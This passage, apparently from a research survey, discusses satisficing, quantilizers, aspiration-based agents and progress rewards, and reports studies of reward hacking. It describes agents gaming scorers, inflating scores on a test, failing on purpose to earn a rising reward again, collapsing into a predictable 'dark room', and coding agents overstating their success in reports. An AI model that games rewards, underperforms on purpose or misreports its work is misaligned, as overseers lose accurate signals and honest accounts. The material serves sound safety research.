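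Sally knows she would accept the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected utility before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. As a maximiser, she would refuse the 9 and take the 10, which gives ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. She therefore has to become a maximiser before the toss to reach her threshold.

Sally runs into trouble because she judges one decision at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it, she would plan to refuse the 9 and would not have to rewrite herself. Armstrong took this as further support, since Sally would then act like a maximiser. Another commenter pointed out that she would do so only when no easier strategy reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 8.5, she could accept the 9.

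The argument shows that turning into a maximiser is one acceptable way for a satisficer to reach its threshold, but not that a satisficer would choose it over the others. Armstrong later came to think the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. In his example, an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and has a minute to get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could first turn itself into a maximiser, write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out another agent to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these are acceptable as long as something presses the button.

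If an agent follows Simon's rule of taking the first acceptable option, its designer can predict its choice only if they know the order in which it considers its options. Buyers determine that order for a house seller, but Simon admitted that no theory predicts it for a chess player.

A target range gives the agent a reason not to become a maximiser, because a maximiser might overshoot it. In Armstrong's 2017 example, a machine draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses which to receive as its utility. Always taking the larger number gives an average of 2/3, and choosing blindly gives 1/2. An agent that has to average very close to 1/2 would therefore miss its target by maximising. If the target is about 0.52, the agent can take the larger number when both are above 1/2 and choose blindly otherwise. But if the target is 2/3, it has to maximise.

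The range therefore prevents maximising only when the designer sets it below the best achievable average. Even then, it does not determine which acceptable policy the agent will follow.

### Quantilizers

One way to fill this gap is to have the agent choose at random among good options that people might plausibly have chosen. Jessica Taylor developed this idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Her *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to those weights.

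Suppose human engineers fix a fault in one of four ways, and a program scores each fix by how few alarms follow. Out of 10,000 fixes, 7,000 are ordinary and score 90, 2,000 are good and score 95, and 999 are excellent and score 98. In the remaining case, an engineer switches off the alarms, which scores 100.

| Who chooses | Chance of switching off the alarms | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | 0.01% | 91.8 |
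| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 0.1% | 98.0 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | 98.0 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100 |

The quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets nearly all the real benefit, with a small risk of the bad fix. Lowering q to 0.01 makes that risk ten times as large and hardly improves the score.

The quantilizer's expected harm has a limit even when nobody knows which actions are bad. It draws from a slice of the trusted distribution with total probability q, so each action in the slice becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the other actions become impossible. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has a higher expected utility.

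The guarantee depends on how good the distribution is. *When to use quantilization* gives an intuition for why people's own behaviour is a reasonable starting point: people may forget to penalise some failures when they write a reward, but they shouldn't leave out the mistakes they often make themselves.

A quantilizer also has some protection against Armstrong's argument. Building a maximiser may be a very good way to reach a threshold, but the quantilizer will rarely do it if people in the trusted distribution almost never would.

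MIRI's summary warns that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A related problem arises when an agent quantilizes each decision separately over a long task. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and a person takes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, causing the disaster once in a billion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could make each action ten times as likely, and so the disaster 1,000 times as likely. Over n decisions, the factor can reach (1/q)^n. Quantilizing once over complete plans limits the factor to 1/q, but it requires a trusted distribution of plans for the entire task, which is hard to obtain for a task with no end.

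The same arithmetic limits how much good a quantilizer can do. If a mathematician's approach to a conjecture has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a proof, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of finding one. Quantilizers suit upkeep goals better, because people already do that work adequately and the designer wants an agent that does it reliably well.

### Aspiration-based agents

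*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) develops the target range into a full planning method. The designer specifies one or more measures of the outcome and a set of acceptable average totals, called the *aspiration*. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The agent never combines the measures into a single score or tries to maximise them.

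With a single measure, the program first calculates the lowest and highest average total the agent can still achieve after each action. Suppose the target is an average of 10 apples. At a wholesaler, the agent could aim for any average from 12 to 20, and at a kiosk it could aim for any average from 0 to 6.

1. The agent provisionally picks an action by any rule the designer likes. Say it picks the wholesaler. The closest it can get to 10 there is 12.
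2. To make up for the excess, it also picks an action on the other side of the target. At the kiosk, the closest it can get is 6.
3. It goes to the wholesaler with probability 2/3 and to the kiosk with probability 1/3. The average is 2/3 × 12 + 1/3 × 6 = 10.
4. At the wholesaler, it finds out which boxes are in stock. With large boxes it can get from 14 to 24 apples, and with small ones from 10 to 16, and the two cases are equally likely. Its target of 12 was at the bottom of the range from 12 to 20, so its new target is at the bottom of the new range. That is 14 with large boxes and 10 with small ones, which again averages 12.
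5. As it buys apples, it subtracts them from the target and repeats the procedure with what is left.

Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its aspiration on average whenever the aspiration is achievable. The proof assumes an accurate model of a finite world in which no state ever repeats. An upkeep goal doesn't fit these assumptions directly, but a designer could divide the work into days and include the time in the state.

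Meeting the target on average is a weak guarantee for some goals. In the example, the agent ends up with 14, 10 or 6 apples. A server that works perfectly on half of all days and not at all on the others has the same 50% average uptime as one that works for twelve hours every day. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make the total vary less.

Their method also addresses the problem of undefined behaviour, because safety rules can guide the free choice in the first step. The agent could favour actions close to what people usually do. It could also avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues recommend making such actions more likely instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one, since maximising a safety score could also have unintended results.

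### How high to set the level

Someone must choose a number for each of these designs. Simon shows that a house seller with enough information can calculate it. Suppose one offer arrives each day, anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000 with equal probability, and a seller who reaches the third day must accept that day's offer. The third offer averages $15,000, so on the second day the seller should accept anything above $15,000. An offer that high arrives half the time and averages $17,500, so waiting until the second day is worth ½ × 17,500 + ½ × 15,000 = $16,250. On the first day, the seller should therefore accept anything above $16,250.

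These thresholds maximise the expected price, so the seller satisfices as a way of optimising, as *We Are Optimizers* recommends. But calculating them requires a deadline and the probabilities of future offers. EverBetter Wine has no deadline and gets better every day, so no threshold is best.

In such cases the level has to be based on what someone needs. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) gives the example of an animal that has to find enough food to survive the night. A company may need its server to work 99.9% of the time, which allows almost nine hours of failure per year. An agent might have to answer a particular set of questions about a field to understand it well enough.

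If the level is too high, the agent may never settle on anything. Shinriki and colleagues study a simple program that chooses repeatedly among options that either succeed or fail. It picks the option with the highest value of

(share of past trials spent on the option) × (average success − level)

Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 40%. With a level of 0.5, only the better option is good enough, so the program settles on it and satisficing amounts to maximising. With a level of 0.3, both are good enough, and the program may settle on the worse one. With a level of 1, both fall short and both values are negative, so the less the program has tried an option, the higher its value. The program keeps switching, and the two values are equal when it spends 60% of its trials on the better option and 40% on the worse one, since 0.6 × −0.4 = 0.4 × −0.6. However long it runs, it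 averages 0.08 fewer successes per trial than it would by always choosing the better option.

Simulations by Shinriki's team show the same pattern. With a level of 1, the program's losses grew steadily. It lost much less when the researchers let it lower the level based on what it had observed, though they haven't proved that their way of lowering it is the best.

On the locked staircase, no policy would meet a level of step 10. If an agent may face a locked door, its designer therefore needs either a modest level, such as step 7, or one that can fall.

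### A level that moves

Simon suggested that people raise the level they accept as good enough when satisfactory options are easy to find, and lower it when they are hard to find. A climber with such a level might first aim for step 7, succeed, and move on to 8 and then 9. If the door is locked, it fails to reach 10 and lowers its level back to 9. It ends up as high as it can go without anyone having to know in advance whether the door was locked. Simon noted that a moving level tends to leave only about one acceptable option. The satisficer then gradually behaves more like a maximiser.

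Without a limit, the level keeps rising. Suppose the agent can play the button game repeatedly, and its level starts at 100 units and rises by 10% after each success. It will need 259 units after ten successes and about 11,700 after fifty. Unlike the maximiser, the agent presses the button every time, so a rising level can be a good way to pursue a goal with no upper limit. For the survey, this would mean publishing an edition that covers 100 papers, then one that covers 110, and so on, so that readers would always have something to use.

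But the agent with a rising level is never permanently satisfied. After each edition, it has a use for more money and computing power, just like an agent that wants the best possible survey. If the designer chose a threshold to keep the agent's demands modest, letting the threshold rise without limit defeats that purpose.

A moving level can also reward an agent for holding back. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it reaches its level, and the next level is always one unit above its latest result. The level is now 11, and the agent can produce at most 20 units. If it produces 20 right away, it earns 1 and can't reach the next level of 21. If it produces 11, then 12, and so on up to 20, it earns 10. If the level also falls after failures, the agent can then fail on purpose and start again. A designer can remove these incentives by raising the level on a fixed schedule that ignores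 the agent's results, but the level could eventually exceed what the agent can do.

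## Whether progress can be earned without getting anywhere

An agent can earn reward without getting anywhere, either by failing on purpose so that it can succeed again or by going in circles, as the bicycle-riding program did. Critics of progress rewards expect the same from any agent that trains for long enough, because progress is hard to measure and agents find the errors in the measure as they train. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who build such rewards, share this worry. In *RARM*, a paper on training robots, they expect agents to exploit any progress that a reward model wrongly detects.

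Defenders reply that the bicycle's designers kept bad accounts. If they had also charged for riding away from the goal, circles would have earned nothing. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out what correct accounts require when an agent earns reward for learning. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise it.)

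### A reward that equals the improvement

Their agent is a program that learns to make predictions. They measure its progress on a fixed test, the "sealed audit", whose questions it cannot choose, see or change. Its loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 a loss of 0.11. After each update, the agent receives

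reward = average loss before the update − average loss after it

If the update made its predictions worse, the reward is negative.

Suppose the loss starts at 2.0, falls to 1.5, rises to 1.8 and falls to 1.2. The rewards are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.6. They add up to 0.8, which is exactly the improvement from 2.0 to 1.2. This works for any number of updates. If E₀ is the loss at the start and E_T the loss after T updates, then

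(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

because the terms in between cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping. The total reward equals the total improvement, whatever the agent did along the way. Since this kind of loss can't fall below zero, the agent can never earn more than E₀.

The same sum limits what an agent can earn from a noisy TV or any other random source. Nobody can predict a fair die with an average loss below 1.79, the natural logarithm of 6. An agent that starts with a loss of 2.5 on die rolls can earn at most 0.71 from them, however long it watches.

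The sum above has no discounting. With a discount factor, an early gain counts for slightly more than the later loss that cancels it. At γ = 0.9, a staircase climber that earns 0.1 for going up a step and loses 0.1 for coming back down on the next move is left with 0.01. If it repeats this forever, it earns about 0.053, which is still less than the 0.1 it would earn by going up once and staying there.

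### What a finite test adds

A real test has a limited number of questions, and a model may do better on those questions than it would on others of the same kind. Let Δ be the largest difference between a model's loss on the test and its true average loss, over all the models the agent could turn into. At worst, the test overstates the starting model's loss by Δ and understates the final model's loss by Δ. The agent's total reward is therefore at most its true improvement plus 2Δ.

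Only the first and last losses remain in the sum, so luck in between doesn't matter, and the limit is the same after ten updates as after ten million. Mittal and Gupta used the proof assistant Lean to check both this result and the exact one.

The size of Δ depends on how many questions the test has and how many models the agent could become. If there are N possible models, all fixed before anyone draws the n questions, then with probability 1 − δ

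Δ ≤ R × √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

where R is the largest possible loss. In their experiments R is about 4.6. For 8,000 possible models, 200 questions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives Δ = 0.82, so the agent could earn up to 1.64 without improving. With 20,000 questions, that falls to 0.16. When Mittal and Gupta measured the gap on tests of different sizes, it shrank at almost exactly the predicted rate, to a little under half each time the test became four times as long.

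The formula gives no useful limit for a large neural network, because the network could become too many different models, including ones that have memorised every question.

### Four ways to break the accounts

The simplest mistake is to reward gains and ignore losses. An agent can then forget something, relearn it and collect the reward again. In the example above, it would earn 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 for an improvement of 0.8, and every further cycle would add more. Mittal and Gupta put a model through such cycles in 20 runs with different random seeds. On average it ended slightly worse than it began, with a signed total of −0.07, but its gains alone added up to 1.42. The gains exceeded the signed total in every run, by an average of 1.49.

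Rewarding the absolute change in success rate would be even worse, because the agent would earn reward for forgetting as well as for relearning. MAGELLAN uses this measure only to choose goals.

A second mistake is to measure improvement on data that the agent chose. Suppose the agent gets better at one kind of puzzle while getting worse at another, and the designer measures only the kind it is practising. Each reward then refers to a different test, so the terms no longer cancel. When Mittal and Gupta scored a model on its own stream of training data, it appeared to improve by 29 to 30, about 40 times its actual improvement of about 0.73 on the sealed test. When they made the stream as biased as possible, the model got slightly worse on the sealed test.

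The robot that opened and closed its eyes in front of a television exploited the same weakness. Oudeyer's team fixed that case by comparing only similar situations, but their robot still measured its progress using experience it had chosen. Most systems that reward curiosity do the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

Even a fixed test fails to measure progress if the agent can study it. When Mittal and Gupta trained a model directly on a 24-question test, its loss on those questions fell by 2.39 because it memorised the answers, but its loss on fresh questions of the same kind rose by 1.50.

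An agent can also learn a test from its scores alone, without seeing any questions. It makes a small random change to its model, requests a score, and keeps the change if the score improves. Some changes are real improvements, but others only suit the questions on that test, and these accumulate over thousands of attempts. With 8,000 scores on a 200-question test, the agent's apparent improvement exceeded its true improvement by 3.24. The gap was above the threshold of 1.64 in all 20 runs.

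This doesn't contradict the theorem. The formula gives a threshold of 1.64 for 8,000 models fixed in advance, one for each score, but the attacker chose each model based on earlier scores. If each score determines whether it keeps or drops one change, 8,000 scores could lead it to any of 2^8000 models, and Δ has to cover them all.

Four defences kept the attack below the threshold. Scoring each model on a fresh random subset of the questions cut the excess to 1.37, not far below 1.64. The other three cut it to zero: rounding the scores, releasing a single score, and using the "ladder", a method from machine-learning competitions that releases a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. These work by giving the attacker less information, and an honest learner would get less too. Rounding, for instance, hides small real improvements along with the lucky ones. A longer test avoids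 that loss of information. The attack succeeded in every run with 800 questions or fewer and in none with 3,200 or more.

### What honest accounts are worth

A reward that an agent can't inflate might still be a poor guide to what it should learn. To check this, Mittal and Gupta gave a program 32 families of grid puzzles to practise, eight of which were pure noise. A program that sought out large prediction errors spent 50.4% of its practice on the noise and ended up filling in 33.8% of the relevant cells correctly. With the sealed-test reward, the program spent 21.9% of its practice on the noise and filled in 38.7% of the cells correctly.

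That clearly beats rewarding errors, but a program that picked puzzles at random spent 25% of its practice on noise and reached 37.6%. A program told in advance which puzzle families were noise reached only 39.1%, so there was little room to improve. Another curiosity method spent 17.9% of its practice on noise, even less than the sealed-test program, but learned less. The experiment shows that measuring progress with sealed tests does no harm here and perhaps helps a little.

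The guarantee also covers only what the test measures. A model can lower its loss by becoming less overconfident, without getting any more answers right. In one experiment, Mittal and Gupta adjusted a model's confidence, which changed its loss but left its accuracy exactly the same in all 20 runs. Becoming less overconfident would be real progress for a weather forecaster, but it may be worth nothing for an agent that has to fill in a grid.

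### Carrying the rule over to tasks

The same arithmetic applies to work on a task. If a designer counts both the rises and the falls in a potential, an agent that repeatedly makes progress and then undoes it earns nothing overall. The agent can then gain from fake progress only if the scorer overrates its final state.

Yang and colleagues use a different rule for their robots, which gives a reward of 1 each time the robot's estimated progress exceeds its previous best and nothing otherwise. A robot can't be rewarded twice for the same progress, so this also prevents circling. But the rule doesn't penalize setbacks, so a climber that reached step 9 and then fell to the bottom would keep all its reward. Yang's team chose the rule because, in their experience, a failing robot often ends up in situations that their model can't match to any stage of the task, so they can't tell how far back it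 has gone.

Hu and colleagues do charge for damage, and they set three requirements for the scorer that computes their potential.

The agent must earn nothing for the files it was given, or for known tricks. If 95% of the records in a damaged database are still correct, for example, a scorer that only counted correct records would give an agent 0.95 for copying it unchanged. The team wrote 14 tricks for each environment, such as submitting empty files, copying the input to the output, or looking for the answers in private folders, and rejected any environment in which one of them scored above zero.

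The potential must also rise to 1 as the agent carries out a correct solution, lie between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, and fall when the agent ruins something it had finished. To test a part of the score, the team damages what that part is supposed to measure and confirms that its value falls.

Finally, the scorer must share no code with the strict checker that determines whether the agent passes. If they shared a bug, an agent that exploited it could collect the full 1.25. With separate code, an agent that exploits only the scorer gets at most 0.25. The agent's files contain none of the grading code.

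These precautions are sensible, but a scorer that resists 14 tricks may still be vulnerable to others. The low weight on progress also doesn't protect the agent's training when every rollout fails. Suppose three failed rollouts end with potentials of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. GRPO scores them −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Because it divides by the standard deviation, multiplying all the potentials by 0.25, or by 0.001, doesn't change these scores. In such groups, the agent learns only from the potential. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, citing a paper in which agents collapsed when such a reward didn't match the task. They consider the reward safe in their own environments only because their potential measures exact progress toward a known answer.

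### When a model has to estimate progress

Nobody can compute the exact progress of a robot folding clothes in front of a camera, so a learned model has to estimate it. Recent measurements show how inaccurate these models are.

Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, trained a model on 200 manipulation tasks to identify which part of a task a robot is working on and then estimate how much of that part is done. If a robot has finished six of the nine steps in assembling a toy aeroplane and is halfway through inserting a screw, its progress is 6.5/9, or 0.72. If it drops the screw, its progress falls to 6/9, or 0.67, but it keeps credit for the wing it attached earlier.

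On 50 tasks that the model had not seen, its typical error (the root mean square, which gives large errors extra weight) was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.227 for Robometer, the best of the other models. An error of 0.18 is almost two steps on the staircase. Models are much more accurate on tasks they have practised. After practising on 15 labelled recordings of each of five long assembly tasks, Grana was off by about 1% to 5% of the whole task. GPT-6, which had no such practice, was off by about 3% to 10% with the same two-stage method. On one of these tasks, assembling a toy car in ten steps, GPT-6 was off by about 1.6 steps when asked for overall progress directly and by about 0.5 when it identified the current step first.

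General ability doesn't guarantee good estimates. *RoboReward* (2026) tested how well models available at the start of the year could score robots' progress. GPT-5.2's average error was 28% larger than that of the older and smaller GPT-5 mini. A specially trained model with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than either.

"True" progress in these tests is partly a convention. Cao's team give every step of a task an equal share of the progress and reset a step to zero when the robot fails at it. People mark where each step ends and where the robot does badly, and a formula turns the marks into a curve. A model with no error would reproduce this curve, which may or may not match what the work is worth. Zhang and colleagues add that progress often can't be read off a single image, since a robot picking up its second object may look just like it did when picking up its first. They also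 warn that tests on smooth, successful recordings can't show whether a model is tracking progress or elapsed time.

The differences show up when a robot loses progress. Nie and colleagues compared their models' estimates before and after the loss in 46 runs where the robot never recovered. A model trained on elapsed time correctly gave the later moment a lower score in only 41.6% of comparisons. Adding the team's labels for setbacks raised this to just 54.5%. They also trained a model to tell successful runs from failed ones. It was right about 95% of the time but couldn't identify when a run went wrong, and robots trained on its progress estimates learned no faster than those trained on estimates from elapsed time alone.

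If an estimate is never off by more than Δ, the earlier argument shows that an agent can gain at most 2Δ from its errors by the end. But we can infer little about the largest error from an average of 0.18. Suppose a model is off by 0.02 in 99% of situations and overrates the remaining 1% by 0.9. Its root-mean-square error is about 0.09, half of Grana's, yet an agent that learns to reach one of those rare situations can collect almost the full reward without doing anything useful. The researchers measured errors on recordings, whereas an agent in training goes wherever the reward is highest.

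Yang and colleagues used five models to compare the reward earned by one successful and one failed attempt to fold a piece of cloth. Their rule gives a reward of 1 for each new high in estimated progress. With the four existing models, the failed attempt earned between 82% and 97% as much as the successful one. With Robometer, it earned 88%, even though in the examples in *Robometer* (2026) the model's estimate falls sharply when a robot drops or spills something. The rule never takes reward back, so a later fall in the estimate doesn't reduce what the attempt has already earned.

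With the researchers' own model, RARM, the failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one. RARM compares the last few camera frames with a recording of one successful attempt, finds the most similar moment, and uses that moment's position in the recording as its estimate of progress. It ignores matches that fall below a confidence threshold. Without the threshold, the failed attempt earned 1.89 times as much as the successful one. The researchers chose this single pair of attempts as an illustration, but they also trained robots with these rewards, which gives the robots a chance to exploit mistakes in them. After 30 practice attempts at handing an object from one arm to the other, a robot trained with RARM succeeded in 14 of 30 tests, compared with 5 of 30 for one rewarded only for success.

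Cao's team compared four reward models on two tasks and found that, apart from ties, those with lower error trained more successful robots. This gives defenders some reason to think that reducing the average error is enough. But it provides little evidence about the critics' main worry, because the robots learned from a fixed set of 45 or 50 recorded attempts per task and couldn't look for situations that the model overrated.

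How the designer uses the estimate also matters. Nie's robots had to give back at the end any reward they had gained from the model's errors, and they learned faster even though the model misjudged many setbacks. Such errors are more dangerous in a reward like Hu's, where the agent keeps its final potential.

### Goals without an answer key

Correct accounts need a fixed standard that the agent can't influence. Hu and colleagues have one because they write the answer before the task. They left out open-ended tasks that ask the agent to "improve this", which have no such answer. They also tried having a language model write the final checker from the files that the agent sees. With this checker, training discarded 88% of rollout groups and did not improve the agent's average score.

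When a goal has no upper limit, the agent can still earn at most E₀ from even a perfect sealed test, so the reward eventually runs out. An agent that has mastered every question on a test about malaria has no reason to learn more about malaria, even though the most important discoveries may concern questions nobody thought to include.

When a designer replaces each test the agent masters, the agent's total reward no longer matches its overall progress. Suppose the designer alternates between two tests, and the agent can remember the material for only one. Each time the test changes, the agent learns the new material, earns the full reward and forgets the old material. It can do this forever without knowing more than it did after the first test.

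The designer can prevent this by adding new questions and keeping all the old ones. If the agent's total reward for each question is its loss when the question was added minus its loss now, forgetting removes the reward for learning. But the agent gets no reward for what it learns before a question is added, so it might do better to wait. And if the agent suggests the questions itself, as a researcher would, it can suggest easy ones.

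Success is easier to define for upkeep goals, since a company can decide in advance what counts as a working server. But it is difficult to keep the agent from influencing the measurement, because an agent that administers a server may also control the logs that record its failures.

For an open problem such as the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2016, any progress score would have relied on someone's estimate of how close a partial proof was to a complete one. An agent could have raised that score by writing partial proofs that looked promising.

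One experiment could do much to settle the dispute. Hu's environments contain exact progress measures. Researchers could hide these, train agents on a learned model's estimates instead, and compare estimated with exact progress throughout a long training run. If the defenders are right, the gap should level off once setbacks count as negative progress and the model is reasonably accurate. If the critics are right, the gap should keep growing as the agent finds new mistakes in the model. Testing agents of several sizes would show whether more capable agents find more mistakes.

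If a goal has no answer key, researchers would have to wait for an answer before they could test a progress measure against it. They could have agents work on many open conjectures, record the progress scores along the way, and check those scores after someone settles the conjectures. A good measure should have given higher scores to work that ended up in a proof or a counterexample than to work that contributed to neither.

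## How language-model agents game and overstate progress

A measure of progress is hardest to protect from gaming when it depends on what the agent writes. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studies a mild case, in which an agent predicts what it will observe next and a program checks the prediction against what happens. The agent can't fake a correct prediction, but it can learn to stay where predictions are easy.

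The agents were Qwen3 language models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of them worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where an agent has up to 50 steps and earns 10 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. Along with each action, the agent predicted a few facts about the next observation, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. The program scored each prediction from 0 to 1. If Φₜ is the score at step t, the agent received

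0.1 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

Falls in the score count as well as rises, so the rewards over a whole attempt telescope to 0.1 times the net change in score. This total can't exceed 0.1, which is 1% of the reward for completing the task.

The formula resembles potential-based shaping, but the theorem behind shaping requires a potential that depends only on the state. Here, two agents in the same kitchen can have different potentials because one predicts better, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, though one might still expect such a small reward to be harmless.

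### Eleven collapses

Wang trained the agents with GRPO, usually in groups of four attempts. Eleven runs kept both the prediction reward and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, nine in ALFWorld and two in WebShop, a simulated online shop. All eleven collapsed, each averaging a success rate below 3% over the last six checks. By the end, the ALFWorld agents predicted almost perfectly but completed hardly any tasks.

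The 4-billion-parameter model's success rate rose to 34% by step 25 of training, started falling around step 45 and reached zero at step 85. Someone who had stopped training at step 25 might have thought the reward was working.

Wang then replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter agent alongside a healthy one. The collapsed agent behaved as if it were in Schmidhuber's dark room, where nothing surprising ever happens. It visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. It also made far fewer invalid moves, so it looked better by that measure.

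### How the small coefficient cancels

Suppose a group consists of four steps from failed attempts, and the steps change the prediction score by 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, which is 0 here, and divides by the standard deviation.

| Change in prediction score | Reward with coefficient 0.1 | Reward with coefficient 0.01 | GRPO score with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 1.34 |
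| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.45 |
| −0.2 | −0.02 | −0.002 | −0.45 |
| −0.6 | −0.06 | −0.006 | −1.34 |

The division cancels the coefficient, as it did for the failed rollouts in the previous section, so the prediction reward alone determines what the agent learns from these steps.

If the last step had completed the task and earned an extra 10, the four GRPO scores with a coefficient of 0.1 would be −0.57, −0.58, −0.59 and 1.73. The prediction reward would then change the score by only about 0.01 from one failure to the next. When a group contains no success, the scores depend entirely on the prediction reward.

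Wang's program compared single steps within a group of up to 200 steps from four attempts. The limit of 0.1 per attempt gave no protection because it applies to the sum over an attempt, which the program never used. The prediction score kept going up and down from one step to the next. An agent that walks into an unfamiliar room will probably predict worse, so that step gets a negative score even if the task requires going there.

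With 200 values in a group, a GRPO score can be as large as about 14, while with four it stays below 2. Wang measured scores of up to 7 to 9 in groups without a success. As the agent fails more often, more groups contain no success, and the prediction reward determines more of the training. In the two runs where Wang tracked this, the share of groups without a success rose to 100% and stayed there.

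If the coefficient really cancels, making it smaller shouldn't help. Wang tried three values:

| Coefficient | Largest GRPO scores | Success in the last six checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ±7.2 | 1.0% |
| 0.03 | ±9.1 | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | ±7.3 | 1.0% |

The cancellation is exact only when the prediction reward accounts for nearly all the variation in the group. The agents also received a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which GRPO amplified too, and Wang didn't record how much the penalty and the prediction reward each contributed. But agents trained with the same penalty and no prediction reward never collapsed.

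### Repairs that worked

The most successful repair was to subtract the group's mean but skip the division. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 household tasks after training.

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 42.9% |
| Task and prediction rewards | 0.7% |
| The same, ignoring groups without a success | 40.7% |
| The same, without the division | 52.9% |
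| Task reward only, without the division | 57.9% |
| Task reward and a reward for rises in prediction score | 32.1% |

Each row is a single training run, and most of the figures have a margin of error of about eight points, so the gap between 52.9% and 57.9% could be due to chance. Once Wang removed the division, the prediction reward had no detectable effect.

The repair has to come early. Wang removed the division by the spread within a group after an agent had already collapsed, then trained it for another 50 steps, but it still completed no tasks. Because the agent never succeeded, the task reward gave it nothing to learn from. Three other training algorithms that don't use this division avoided the collapse with the same prediction reward.

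The last row of the table comes from a separate version that rewarded rises in the prediction score and ignored falls. The agent's accuracy levelled off at about 92% but kept fluctuating, so it could earn reward repeatedly for recovering from its own mistakes. Late in training it received about 0.0095 per step, or almost 0.5 over 50 steps, which is about five times the limit when falls also count. This agent did worse than the one with only the task reward, though the margins of error overlap, and a second run suggested the same.

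In their proofs about hidden tests, Mittal and Gupta warn against rewarding gains while ignoring losses. Yet in Wang's experiment, the agent rewarded this way kept completing some tasks, while the agents whose rewards also counted losses collapsed. Counting losses limits the total reward, but that helps little when the training algorithm doesn't maximise the total.

In another version, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers that varied about as much. Success fell to 23% in the last six checks but never to zero. Amplified noise therefore harms training, but a complete collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can increase by its own behaviour.

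Wang also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to write the correct prediction as text, with no reward attached. Average success over three runs rose from 44.1% to 59.5%. But training it to write shuffled predictions or random words worked at least as well, so the gain didn't come from learning to predict the world. With the 8-billion-parameter model, two of the three runs on correct predictions collapsed and the third reached 85%.

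All these results come from one family of small models trained with a quarter of the usual budget, and Wang ran most versions only once. The cancellation is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the model.

### Why the progress reward of Hu and colleagues worked

Hu and colleagues also trained on groups in which every attempt failed, and their agents improved. Their coefficient was 0.25, larger than any Wang tried, so a gentler reward can't explain why their agents improved while Wang's collapsed. Group size is unlikely to explain it either. Hu and colleagues used groups of 24 attempts, but Wang's agents collapsed with groups of 4, 8 and 16, and those trained with the largest groups collapsed slightly sooner than those trained with the smallest.

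The most promising explanation is that the rewards measure different things. An agent rewarded for prediction can predict perfectly by standing still, which guarantees that it fails the task. Hu's reward measures how much of the task the agent has completed, so the agent can't maximise it without doing the work. Even when every attempt fails and this measure becomes the whole objective, the objective is still to finish the database.

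Yu (2026) found the same pattern on school mathematics problems in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a small penalty for length, so when every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest scored best. A model that started at about 71% accuracy averaged 8% after 40 training steps, and its answers had shrunk to at most a few words. The model collapsed with all three penalties Yu tried, but not when Yu removed the division.

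Yu then changed the reward to favour longer wrong answers, and in another run to favour wrong answers in the correct format. Neither model collapsed. GRPO amplified these rewards as well, but a model can still give an answer while padding or formatting it, which it can't do if it stops after one word. These were single short runs, so the results are only suggestive.

The training program also compared whole attempts in Hu's work and single steps in Wang's. If the program scores a whole attempt, a fall in progress cancels an earlier rise before the score is used in training. But rewarding individual turns isn't harmful in itself, since Ma and colleagues got their best results by crediting each turn with the progress made from then on. Wang's program, by contrast, credited each step only with the change at that step.

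The models also differed in size, and nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time. A good first test would keep Wang's setup but replace the prediction score with the share of the household task completed. If the agents still collapsed, the step-by-step comparison would be the more likely cause.

### Claims of work that agents didn't do

Wang's program could check the agents' predictions against the facts, but people who use agents often have only the agent's own report of what it did. Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied real conversations in which coding agents admitted to making a false report. The most common kind of false report was overstated success. Zhang points out that a grader who gives credit for stated success may reward the report instead of the work.

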